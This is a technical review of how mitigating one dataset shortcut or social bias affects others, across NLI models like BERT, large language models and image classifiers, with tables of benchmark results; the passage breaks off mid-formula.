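Both main mitigations start with a bias-only model, whose input might be the hypothesis without the premise or a few measures of word overlap. For each training pair, it assigns a probability b(k) to every label k. Engineers then freeze this model and use its probabilities to train the main model.

Reweighting gives each training pair the weight 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the probability the bias-only model gives to the correct label y. The training loss is the weighted average of the losses on the individual pairs. When the bias-only model gives entailment 80% and the other two labels 10% each, the pair's weight is 0.2 if entailment is correct and 0.9 if neutral is correct.

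In a product of experts, if the main model gives label k the probability p(k), the combined probability is

p(k) × b(k) / Σ p(j) × b(j),

where the sum runs over all the labels j. Training lowers the loss of this combination by changing only the main model. In the same example, suppose the main model is undecided and gives each label a third. The combination then gives entailment 80%, so the main model has little to gain if entailment is correct. If neutral is correct, the main model must give it about 82% just to bring the combined probability up to 50%. He and colleagues show that when the bias-only model is certain and right, the pair teaches the main model nothing.

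A bias-only model can capture cues that nobody has identified, as long as those cues are in the part of the input it receives. He et al. tested this by adding a label word to the start of every SNLI hypothesis. In training, the word was the correct label 90% of the time and a random label otherwise, while in testing it was always random. Models with standard training lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with training without the cue. Models trained against a hypothesis-only model lost about 5 points at most, even though the researchers had not designed that model to target the added word.

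### One mitigation, several tests

Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a separate mitigation for each of three shortcuts, then tried to combine the mitigations. The table shows accuracy in percent. The length test adds irrelevant words so that the two sentences differ in length.

| Shortcut treated | Method | HANS | Hard SNLI | Pattern test | Length test | Ordinary MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
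| None | Standard training | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| Word overlap | Reweighting | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis cues | Reweighting | 65.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis cues | Product of experts | 63.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Length | Reweighting | 56.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 80.3 |
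| Length | Product of experts | 59.5 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 80.9 |
| All three | Multiplied weights | 54.6 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| All three | Multiplied experts | 61.5 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| All three | Ensemble of three models | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 84.5 |

Reducing reliance on word overlap raised accuracy on HANS by 5 to 7 points and lowered it on both tests of hypothesis cues. This looks like the whac-a-mole effect, but the losses are small. The pattern test has only about 370 pairs, so the drop from 73.9% to 70.1% is about 14 pairs. On the hard SNLI subset, which has about 3,200 pairs, the loss was also small, but both methods produced one, 0.8 points with a product of experts and 1.3 with reweighting.

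Mitigating the length bias hurt accuracy more on HANS, where reweighting lowered it from 63.8% to 56.9%. The additive rule would predict this loss if length had been offsetting word overlap, but Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs also fell by about three points, so the model may have become worse at the task in general.

Mitigating reliance on hypothesis cues had little effect on the other tests. On the two tests designed for those cues, product of experts slightly lowered accuracy and reweighting raised it by less than a point, although Liu and colleagues write that each mitigation improved performance on its own tests.

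HANS has 30,000 pairs, so the choice of pairs has little effect on scores, but scores vary a lot between training runs. In Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, five standard BERT models that differed only in their random seeds averaged 38.9% on one group of non-entailment pairs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. A difference of one or two points on HANS is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

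Using a stronger model can also help more than any of these mitigations. With standard training, RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT, scored 80.0% on HANS, 80.0% on hard SNLI and 79.2% on the pattern test.

### Why combining the mitigations went badly

Combining all three mitigations in one training loss gave HANS scores of 54.6% and 61.5%, both below standard training. Liu and colleagues first multiplied the three weights for each pair. Suppose all three bias-only models give the correct label a probability of 60% on one pair and 20% on another. A single mitigation would give the second pair twice the weight of the first (0.8 compared with 0.4), but multiplying three such weights gives it eight times the weight. Training then concentrates on the pairs that all the bias-only models get wrong.

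The other version multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of all three bias-only models. This treats the three shortcuts as independent evidence. If each bias-only model gives entailment 60% and the other labels 20%, their product gives entailment 93%. That is right if the cues are independent, but if all three reflect the same pattern, the true figure is still 60%. The main model would then learn to correct for a shortcut much weaker than the product suggests. Overlap and length could easily be related in this way, though Liu and colleagues do not report testing this.

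Combining three separately reweighted models avoided the problem and scored 72.5% on HANS, compared with 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9% for the individual models. But averaging several models often raises accuracy anyway, and the baseline is a single standard model, so some of the gain may be unrelated to shortcuts. The ensemble also takes three times as much compute to run as a single model.

### Can treating hypothesis cues help with word overlap?

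A hypothesis-only model never sees the premise, so it cannot detect word overlap, and training against one should do little to improve performance on HANS. He et al. tested this on three networks. They trained against a hypothesis-only model using a method that amounts to a product of experts, and compared this with a mitigation whose bias-only model had overlap features.

The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the non-entailment answer on HANS. A network scores low if it rarely gives this answer when it should. Each cell lists the results for reordered words, unbroken stretches and complete clauses, in that order.

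| Network | Standard training | Against hypothesis cues | Against overlap features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.8 / 0.4 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 23.7 / 40.8 | 70.9 / 41.2 / 61.0 |
| ESIM | 3.2 / 4.6 / 2.8 | 10.5 / 16.3 / 29.3 | 19.6 / 39.4 / 48.3 |
| Decomposable Attention | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 1.7 / 5.5 / 8.4 | 27.1 / 44.9 / 48.3 |

Mitigating hypothesis cues helped less than mitigating overlap in eight of the nine comparisons, which He et al. attribute to the hypothesis-only model not capturing overlap. The Decomposable Attention network, which ignores word order, gained almost nothing from mitigating hypothesis cues. But BERT improved a great deal on all three kinds of pair, and on reordered words it did better than with the mitigation aimed at overlap.

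Liu and colleagues used nearly the same method on BERT and found no change in the overall HANS score. The results may differ partly because He and colleagues' standard BERT answered "entailment" to almost every HANS example. They also trained the treated BERT for eight passes through the data and the standard one for four. Longer training is probably not the main reason, though. When Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained a standard BERT for 20 passes instead of three, its HANS accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%.

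Mitigating one shortcut can therefore reduce a model's reliance on another, increase it or leave it unchanged, and results for the same pair of shortcuts can differ between experiments.

The measured effect of a mitigation also depends on the test. He and colleagues also used a test that lowers word overlap by adding phrases such as "true is true". On its entailment pairs, the mitigation with overlap features lowered BERT's F1 score from 19.2 to 15.0, even though it targets overlap bias, while the hypothesis-only mitigation raised the score to 27.5. He and colleagues think the added phrases may affect the models in other ways, so a low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies on overlap.

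### The neglected side of word overlap

Overall accuracy on HANS can rise even when accuracy on one of its two halves falls. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT with a product of experts whose bias-only model was a very small language model. Overall accuracy on HANS rose from 63.9% to 66.9%. Accuracy on the non-entailment half rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but on the entailment half, where relying on word overlap gives the right answer, it fell from 98.5% to 71.6%.

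HANS also covers only high word overlap, so it cannot reveal errors that occur when overlap is low. Rajaee and colleagues defined overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, and sorted SNLI pairs by it. With full overlap, standard BERT was right on 99.7% of entailment pairs and 13.3% of non-entailment pairs. With overlap above zero but below 20%, it was right on 55.5% of entailment pairs and 96.7% of non-entailment pairs. The model had apparently learned that few shared words mean "no entailment".

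In tests, three mitigations for word-overlap bias all improved accuracy on non-entailment pairs with full overlap. None helped much on entailment pairs with low overlap, where the treated models performed about as badly as the standard one. So a mitigation for "word overlap" may cover only part of that shortcut.

One of the three mitigations worked like JTT, the method that gives more weight to a first model's mistakes. It continued training on examples that a simple word-counting model had never learned, or had learned and then forgotten. Those examples include non-entailment pairs with full overlap, like the ones in HANS, but the benefit hardly changed when Rajaee and colleagues removed such pairs from the extra training. The method must therefore have reduced reliance on overlap without depending mainly on these direct counterexamples, which makes its effects on other shortcuts harder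 to predict.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Real language datasets contain an unknown number of overlapping cues. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, avoided this problem by planting two independent shortcuts in six tasks, three using sequences of numbers and three using sentences. One shortcut was a particular word or number, and the other was a match between the two inputs.

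In the lexical task, for instance, the model had to tell synonyms from antonyms in sentence pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". For the word cue, the researchers replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailment pairs and with "love" in some non-entailment pairs. For the overlap cue, they added an opening phrase to each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in entailment pairs and different phrases in non-entailment pairs.

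They then tried to mitigate only the word cue. They supplied the probabilities that a model relying on this cue would give, rather than training a bias-only model, so an inaccurate bias-only model cannot explain the results. Besides the two methods above, they tested confidence regularisation, which trains a new model to copy a standard one but with less confidence where the shortcut is strong.

The table shows how often BERT's answers matched the untreated overlap cue, averaged over the values of the other cue and the correct answer. A model that ignored the cue would match it 50% of the time.

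| Task | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Compare sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Logic | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Common sense | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% |

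Reweighting and the product of experts increased agreement with the overlap cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased it in three and reduced it in the other three. The mitigations had worked by the usual measure. In the lexical task, for example, agreement with the word cue fell from 90.2% to between 42% and 50%.

This is clearer evidence of the whac-a-mole effect than any result on HANS. A model that follows the overlap cue 75% of the time on average, and no more often when the cue misleads, still gets at least a quarter of the misleading pairs right, while a model that follows it 99.9% of the time gets almost none right.

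The increase in agreement with the overlap cue could occur even if the cue did not become stronger. Suppose the word cue has a strength of 5, the overlap cue 3 and the core feature 1, and the two shortcuts agree on half of the pairs that contain both. The model always follows the word cue, so it matches the overlap cue on only half of those pairs. Once the model ignores the word cue, the overlap cue always outweighs the core feature, and the model matches it on 100% of those pairs, although its strength is still 3.

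The switch was most complete on tasks BERT could not do without a shortcut. On divisibility and common sense, its accuracy with neither shortcut present was about 50%, the same as guessing, both before and after mitigation. BERT compared first numbers with 94.5% accuracy, and on that task its agreement with the overlap cue rose only slightly. The logic task is an exception, because BERT solved it perfectly when neither cue was present but followed the overlap cue 90.4% of the time after reweighting. A model that has learned the core feature may therefore still not use it when a shortcut is available.

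### What the treated models still represent

Mendelson and Belinkov looked inside the models for the shortcut that mitigation targeted. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's internal features whether a sentence pair had full word overlap. They measured compression, which is higher when the probe can extract this information more easily. BERT scored 1.9 before training on the task and 3.2 after standard training on MNLI. With mitigation, it scored between 3.6 and 4.9, and accuracy on the corresponding non-entailment pairs in HANS rose from 38.9% to between 53% and 75%.

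Overlap therefore misled the treated models less, even though they represented it more clearly. One mitigation weights each pair by (1 − b(y)) raised to a power. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened it by increasing the power from 1 to 4, the probe could extract overlap more easily.

The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, two treated models represented overlap less clearly than the standard one. For negation words on MNLI, models that represented the cue more clearly tended to improve less on the hard subset, though this correlation comes from only seven models.

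Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe shows what information is available, not what the model uses to decide. A model might need to recognise overlap to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov also say that more accessible information is not necessarily bad. But their results show that a mitigation can change a model's answers without removing the shortcut from its internal features, so the model might use it again after later training.

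### Rewriting the training data

An engineer can also edit pairs instead of reweighting them. This produces counterfactually augmented data, which are examples that people or programs have changed slightly, often just enough to change the correct label. Alavi cites a 2022 study by Joshi and He as evidence that such data can be ineffective or even harmful. One danger is that an edit changes a pair's meaning but nobody updates the label, which teaches the model to ignore the core feature.

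Alavi's own experiment used 12 families of rewrites that were meant to preserve the label. Training on all 12 gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 59.0% for standard training. Three methods that selected rewrites automatically scored between 62.3% and 62.8%. One of them looked for shortcuts in the model's mistakes, and the only features it confirmed were stylistic.

Using every rewrite scored only about two points higher than selecting among them, which is a small difference given how much HANS scores vary. But selection takes extra work and did not help. The 5.7-point gain over standard training is similar to what Liu and colleagues got by addressing word overlap directly, though the two experiments had different starting points.

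### Several shortcuts in prompts for large language models

Most of these experiments used BERT or models of a similar age. Large language models can do the task from a written instruction, but they too have trouble when several cues point the same way. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, built a benchmark, MB-Ben, that puts three or five cues into each pair. They first tested which cues still influenced GPT-5.1 and chose five that push it towards "entailment":

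- the hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise
- more than 80% of the words overlap
- the two sentences have very similar meanings by an automatic measure
- one of them contains a speculative word such as "might"
- the premise names a mostly male occupation and the hypothesis says "he".

Each version has 6,000 pairs, divided equally among the three labels, so guessing would score 33.3%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

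| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.1 considerably with three cues but hardly at all with five. Existing mitigations for language models, which mostly adjust output probabilities, did not solve the problem either. With five cues, the best of them raised Qwen3-235B from 53.2% to 54.8%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 34.2% to 41.9%.

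Some of the errors may not be due to shortcuts. In the neutral pairs, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex, without giving their gender, and the hypothesis calls the person "he". Sun and colleagues label these pairs neutral because Alex could be a woman. Many readers would take "he" to mean Alex and answer "entailment". A model that does the same may be following an ordinary convention about pronouns rather than an occupational stereotype.

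The benchmark measures the effect of accumulating cues, not whether mitigating one increases reliance on another. A smaller experiment comes closer to testing this, using pairs in which two cues conflict. High similarity suggests "entailment", while low word overlap suggests "neutral". Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, scored 71.5% on pairs with only low overlap, 73.6% on pairs with only high similarity and 74.3% on pairs with both. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.2%, 64.9% and 65.3%, respectively.

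Sun and colleagues conclude that the two cues partly cancel out. If so, removing one could expose the other, as happened with the car pictures. But scores on pairs with both cues were less than a point higher than on pairs with only high similarity, and the three sets contain different sentences, so the cancellation is not well established.

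## Social bias in language models: reducing one kind and measuring the rest

A social bias, unlike the dataset biases above, is a model's tendency to link a group of people with a stereotype, such as women with nursing. Developers usually try to reduce one kind, such as gender bias, and then test only that kind. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested the other kinds as well.

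They used ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama, Qwen, GPT-Neo, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They applied four mitigation techniques to each model, targeting race, gender, religion and profession separately. They then tested each of the 160 resulting models on all four dimensions, which gave 160 results for the targeted dimension and 480 for the others.

### Separating stereotypes from coherence

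The StereoSet test gives a model a sentence and compares the probabilities of three continuations. For example, after "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotypical continuation is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotypical one is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails.

The stereotype score is the percentage of items where the model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, so the ideal is 50. The coherence score is the percentage where at least one of these two is more probable than the unrelated sentence. A third score combines them:

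combined score = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50.

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If its coherence falls to 80, the combined score falls to 64, even though the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. The study's main figures use the combined score, so they can't show by themselves that one bias has replaced another.

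### Did the mitigations work on their own targets?

Two of the techniques remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal features. To find this direction for gender, Chand and colleagues fed the model contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtracted the internal features of one phrase from those of the other, and found the main direction in which these differences vary. Logit steering removes it from the second-to-last layer while the model runs, and activation patching removes it from the last five layers.

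Prompt debiasing adds an instruction, such as one to treat all genders equally. BiasEdit changes weights in the second-to-last layer to make the stereotype and the anti-stereotype equally probable, and is designed to preserve the model's other predictions.

BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs. Prompting did so in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. BiasEdit's figure may overstate its effectiveness, because it learned its edits from StereoSet examples. Each technique had 40 runs, and 78 of the 160 lowered the targeted score. The other 82 are poor tests of whether reducing one bias increases another, because the targeted bias didn't go down.

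### How often the other dimensions got worse

The combined score fell significantly in 31.5% of the untargeted results (about 151 of 480) and rose significantly in 20.6% of the targeted ones. Chand and colleagues conclude that harm to untargeted dimensions was more common than success on the targeted one, but this compares a rate of harm with a rate of benefit. A test of whether untargeted dimensions are harmed more often would compare the rate of harm on them with the rate on targeted dimensions.

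The averages suggest that the techniques may not trade one bias for another. The combined score for profession fell by 3.16 points when profession was the target and by 3.20 when race was. If there had been a trade, profession should have scored better when it was the target.

Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell more in the smaller ones. In one BiasEdit run, an untargeted stereotype score improved by one of the three largest margins in the study, but coherence dropped by more than 20 points.

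The stereotype score alone is a better guide to substitution. In untargeted dimensions, its changes ranged from −13.35 to +23.11 points. Both extremes were religion scores in runs that targeted race. StereoSet has only 78 religion items, compared with 976 for race, so the largest rise amounts to about 18 items. That rise is also the most extreme of 120 untargeted religion results.

In 35 of the 78 runs that improved the stereotype score on their target (45%), the score got worse elsewhere, and chance alone would give about half. Chand and colleagues also report that nearly half of all runs lowered stereotype scores in untargeted dimensions. They take this as evidence against an earlier study by Lu and colleagues, in which side effects were usually beneficial. It is reasonable evidence against that claim, but it doesn't show that side effects are usually harmful.

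They think this happens because models don't store gender, race and religion as separate concepts, so changing one disturbs the others. They also think the interventions damage the model's general competence, which fits the loss of coherence better than a simple swap of biases would.

### Training on gender alone

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tried to reduce gender bias by training instead of editing. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable. Their questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of nine kinds of social bias. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. For example, one describes a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half add enough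 information to identify the right person.

After training on 3,847 gender questions, all three models were more accurate overall on every kind of bias. On ambiguous questions about other kinds of bias, accuracy rose in 19 of 27 comparisons, but it fell in all three models on those about physical appearance. The table shows accuracy on the ambiguous physical appearance questions in percent.

| Model | Ambiguous questions, before → after | Questions with enough information, before → after |
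|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 → 77.8 | 47.3 → 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 43.3 | 68.0 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 → 85.7 | 66.9 → 75.6 |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. Paraschou and colleagues tested the changes with McNemar's test, which suits before-and-after results on the same questions. Mistral's and Llama's losses on appearance are too large to attribute to chance. Qwen's smaller loss is less certain, because the same table lists a p-value of 1.611, and a probability can't exceed 1.

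Paraschou and colleagues interpret the losses as gender training making other biases worse, but the table also fits a simpler explanation, that the models guessed more often without their guesses becoming more biased. A valid answer to an ambiguous question can be wrong only by naming someone, so the models had become more likely to name a person. This helped when the question contained enough information and hurt when it didn't. Accuracy doesn't distinguish stereotypical wrong answers from anti-stereotypical ones, so it can't show whether the guesses became more biased.

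In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) got a result that seems to show the opposite. They also used DPO, but trained on StereoSet sentences and tested on the ambiguous half of BBQ. Training on gender examples alone worked about as well as training on race, gender, religion and profession together, even though only 993 of StereoSet's 8,497 examples are about gender. Ordinary fine-tuning, which shows the model only the preferred answers, generalised best when the training data covered all four kinds of bias. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gender examples may be of higher quality or may implicitly cover other biases.

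Their score counts an answer as bias-free if it is anti-stereotypical or some form of "unknown", so the score can rise because a model more often declines to choose. Their detailed results for DPO on all four kinds of bias make it possible to separate these two types of answer. The last column, calculated from those results, is the share of stereotypical answers among those that chose one of the two people or groups.

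| Model | Bias-free score (%), before → after | "Unknown" answers (%), before → after | Stereotypical share of the other answers (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 → 58.6 | 24.6 → 37.3 | 63.2 → 66.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2 → 85.9 | 70.1 → 78.2 | 62.8 → 64.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 53.9 → 60.8 | 17.8 → 28.6 | 56.1 → 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 46.8 → 53.5 | 14.3 → 24.0 | 62.1 → 61.1 |
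| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3 → 43.4 | 10.9 → 10.3 | 62.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 → 45.9 | 24.5 → 17.3 | 65.9 → 65.4 |

In all six models, the bias-free score moved in the same direction as the share of "unknown" answers. When the models did choose, they picked the stereotype about as often as before. So DPO mainly changed how often the models declined to guess. If gender-only training works the same way, it would make sense that it also reduces other biases, because a model can decline to guess about any group. The two DPO studies would then be compatible, since training can make a model decline more often or less often.

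### Ordinary classifiers

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in classifiers that make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Fairness methods typically try to equalise outcomes or error rates across one protected attribute, such as sex. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) measured how such methods affected fairness on attributes they ignored. Fairness on those attributes fell in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. How far the average exceeds chance depends on how small a decrease counts, but chance is unlikely to explain the 88.3%.

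The harm was smaller when the two attributes were more positively correlated. To see why, suppose a lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and approves 50% of young men, 80% of older men, 10% of young women and 40% of older women. Within each sex, the approval rate is 30 points higher for older applicants. If 80 of the women are older but only 20 of the men are, the lender approves 48% of older applicants and 42% of young ones, a gap of 6 points.

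The lender now raises the approval rate for all women by 22 points, which makes their average equal to men's. Most of the women are older, so older applicants gain more than young ones, and approvals rise to 65.6% for older applicants and 46.4% for young ones. The age gap has tripled to about 19 points, although being older still adds exactly 30 points within each sex. In the overall averages, the bias against women had offset part of the bias against the young. If most of the older applicants were men instead, equalising the average rates for men and women would shrink the age gap from 54 points to 19.

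This is close to what happened with the car pictures, where correcting for the background exposed a reliance on the object that the background had partly cancelled. The practical consequence is also the same, since the lender would need to correct for age as well. The study on classifiers is therefore the one in this section most similar to the whac-a-mole effect, though its overall rates don't show how often cancellation was the cause.

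### Telling substitution from damage and noise

A stereotype score is harder to compare with a shortcut. StereoSet has no correct continuation, so it can't measure a loss of accuracy, and a stereotype about religion isn't a cue that the model uses to solve a task about race. If the score worsens for a type of bias that the intervention didn't target, one bias may have replaced another, the intervention may have damaged the model, or the score may have changed by chance.

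Chance probably doesn't explain most of the falls in the combined score. At the 5% threshold that Chand and colleagues used, chance alone should produce about 12 significant falls in 480 results, far fewer than the 151 they found. But their test for individual results treats the scores before and after as independent samples, even though both come from the same sentences. A paired test and a second set of sentences would give a firmer answer, especially for religion, where a score near 50 has a standard error of almost 6 points.

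Damage explains the combined score more easily than it explains rising stereotype scores. A model that could no longer tell the continuations apart at all would score about 50, so severe damage should make a stereotyped model look fairer. Xu and colleagues found something similar with Task Vector, which trains a copy of the model to be biased and then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. It raised Llama's bias-free score from 52.4% to 82.8%, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 62.8% on a test of yes-or-no questions and from 94% to 60% on a cause-and-effect test with two options per question.

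The most useful control would be a sham mitigation, which disturbs the model as strongly as the real one but doesn't target any social bias. For logit steering and activation patching, researchers could remove a random direction, scaled to change the internal features by the same amount. For prompting, they could add an equally long instruction about spelling. For BiasEdit, they could equalise the probabilities of sentences that differ only in something harmless, such as the colour of a car.

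Substitution would be the likelier cause if the real mitigation raised untargeted stereotype scores more often than the sham did, in runs where the targeted score fell and coherence held steady. If the sham raised them just as often, substitution would not be needed to explain the rises. The comparison should also cover several mitigation strengths, because Chand and colleagues always removed the whole bias direction, so their results can't show whether other biases grow gradually as the targeted one shrinks.

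On BBQ, researchers would also need to separate how often a model answers from which answer it picks. The stereotypical share in the table above does this only roughly, because a model that declines more often may answer a different mix of questions. A cleaner test would remove the "unknown" option so that the model must choose an answer to every ambiguous question, and count the stereotypical choices for each kind of bias before and after training.

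## Treating all known shortcuts together

When mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on another, the obvious remedy is to mitigate both. Li and colleagues tried this on UrbanCars by providing labels for both the background and the object to GroupDRO, domain-independent training (DI), subsampling and DFR. Each method had widened the gap for one cue when given labels only for the other, but with both sets of labels, every gap was smaller than under standard training.

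| Method, with both labels | Accuracy on data like training (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DI | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Because ordinary accuracy fell too, GroupDRO and DFR, like subsampling, did worse than standard training on pictures where only the background misled. GroupDRO classified 80.7% of them correctly and DFR 79.0%, compared with 82.3% for standard training. DI did better in all three conditions, with 86.8% where only the background misled, 88.0% where only the object did and 89.4% where both did.

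This may be because DI, given both labels, can train a separate output layer for each of the four combinations of background and object. Neither cue varies within a combination, so each output layer can classify the pictures only by the car.

### The shortage of counterexamples

Some loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable, because the shortcuts help on data like the training data. The rest probably comes from a shortage of pictures. Subsampling on both cues keeps only 80 of the 8,000 training pictures, or 1%. GroupDRO keeps them all, but both cues mislead in only 20 of them, ten for each kind of car, and a large network can memorise those 20.

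Each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of groups. If the new cue also matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the others, the rarest group becomes 20 times smaller. With a third such cue, UrbanCars would have 16 groups, and the rarest would contain 0.5 pictures on average. To get back to ten pictures in that group, the dataset would need 80,000 pictures of each kind of car, and someone would have to label all three cues in every picture.

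### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, creates the missing pictures by editing existing ones. It needs a suitable edit for each shortcut, but no labels for the cues in individual pictures. It has four steps:

1. Make edited copies of the training pictures, with one kind of edit per shortcut. On UrbanCars, the edits swap backgrounds or side objects between city cars and country cars. On ImageNet, they are the watermark, texture and background edits that Li and colleagues also tested separately.
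2. Pass all the pictures through one shared network, but train a separate last layer for each kind of edit and another for unedited pictures.
3. Train one more layer, the shift classifier, to recognise which edit a picture has had, if any. This training does not change the shared network, which would otherwise learn features just for recognising edits.
4. For a new picture, add up the scores from the last layers, giving more weight to those whose kind of edit the shift classifier considers more likely.

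The layers are separate because the edits can conflict. For example, training a layer on style-transferred pictures can increase its reliance on the carton watermark, which the watermark edits are meant to prevent.

On UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the gap when both were misleading to 5.9. Ordinary accuracy was 96.7%, less than a point lower than with standard training. The table shows the results on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues trained only the last layers of a ResNet-50. The middle rows come from simpler versions of the method.

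| Last layers | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no edits | 76.4 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| One layer, all edits | 76.0 | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| Separate layers, equal weights | 75.8 | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 4.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3 | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

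The full method narrowed every gap. Without the shift classifier, the carton gap went back up to 36. That exceeds the gap with no edits by only three cartons, but the watermark gap, which covers all 1,000 classes, also nearly tripled. This is probably because only one of the four last layers had trained on random watermarks, so with equal weights the other three could override it.

A single layer trained on all the edits also narrowed every gap. The edits seem to interfere with one another enough to weaken the result, but not enough to bring back the whac-a-mole effect. But the single layer did better than the full method on ImageNet-R, whose drawings and embroidery don't closely resemble any of the edited pictures. The shift classifier may help most when the test pictures look like the edited training pictures, as they do in the watermark and style-transfer tests.

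The method also worked on a stronger network. With features from the large MAE model, it narrowed all five gaps and reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 points. The watermark gap fell from 4.4 points to 1.7.

Its main limitation is that an engineer must already know the types of shortcut and have edits that undo them. UrbanCars suits it especially well because Li and colleagues made the pictures as collages, and pasting in a new background repeats that process. In their paper on BAdd, Sarridis and colleagues object that the necessary preprocessing, such as cutting out objects, is difficult or even infeasible on other datasets. Alavi found that the quality of the edits also matters. A method that chose from a library of exact edits beat every method that used group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With automatically generated edits, it did worse than with exact ones but still beat standard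 training on five of six benchmarks.

It can also matter whether the edits change both cues in the same picture. In Alavi's logistic model, shortcuts keep some of their weight if each edit randomises only one of them. In the earlier worked example, the car's body has a salience of 2.20 and the background and object have 2.94 each. If half of the training pictures get a random background and the other half a random object, each cue keeps half its weight, or 1.47. When both cues mislead, the margin is then 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75, so the classifier still gets those pictures wrong. Randomising both cues in every picture raises the margin to 2.20. This may be why Last Layer Ensemble, which trains each layer on one kind of edit, has its largest remaining gap on UrbanCars when both cues mislead.

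### Balancing the groups' losses

When no suitable edits exist, training has to make better use of the few counterexamples in the data. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) divides the training examples into groups and gives each group its own objective. The groups are defined only by which cues mislead, so two cues give four groups instead of eight, and each group contains both classes.

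Relying on a shortcut lowers the loss (the training error) in groups where the cue is right and raises it where the cue misleads. Learning the core feature lowers the loss in every group. Kim and colleagues therefore train the network on a weighted sum of the group losses and periodically adjust the weights to reduce

Σ wᵢLᵢ + λ‖Σ wᵢ∇Lᵢ‖².

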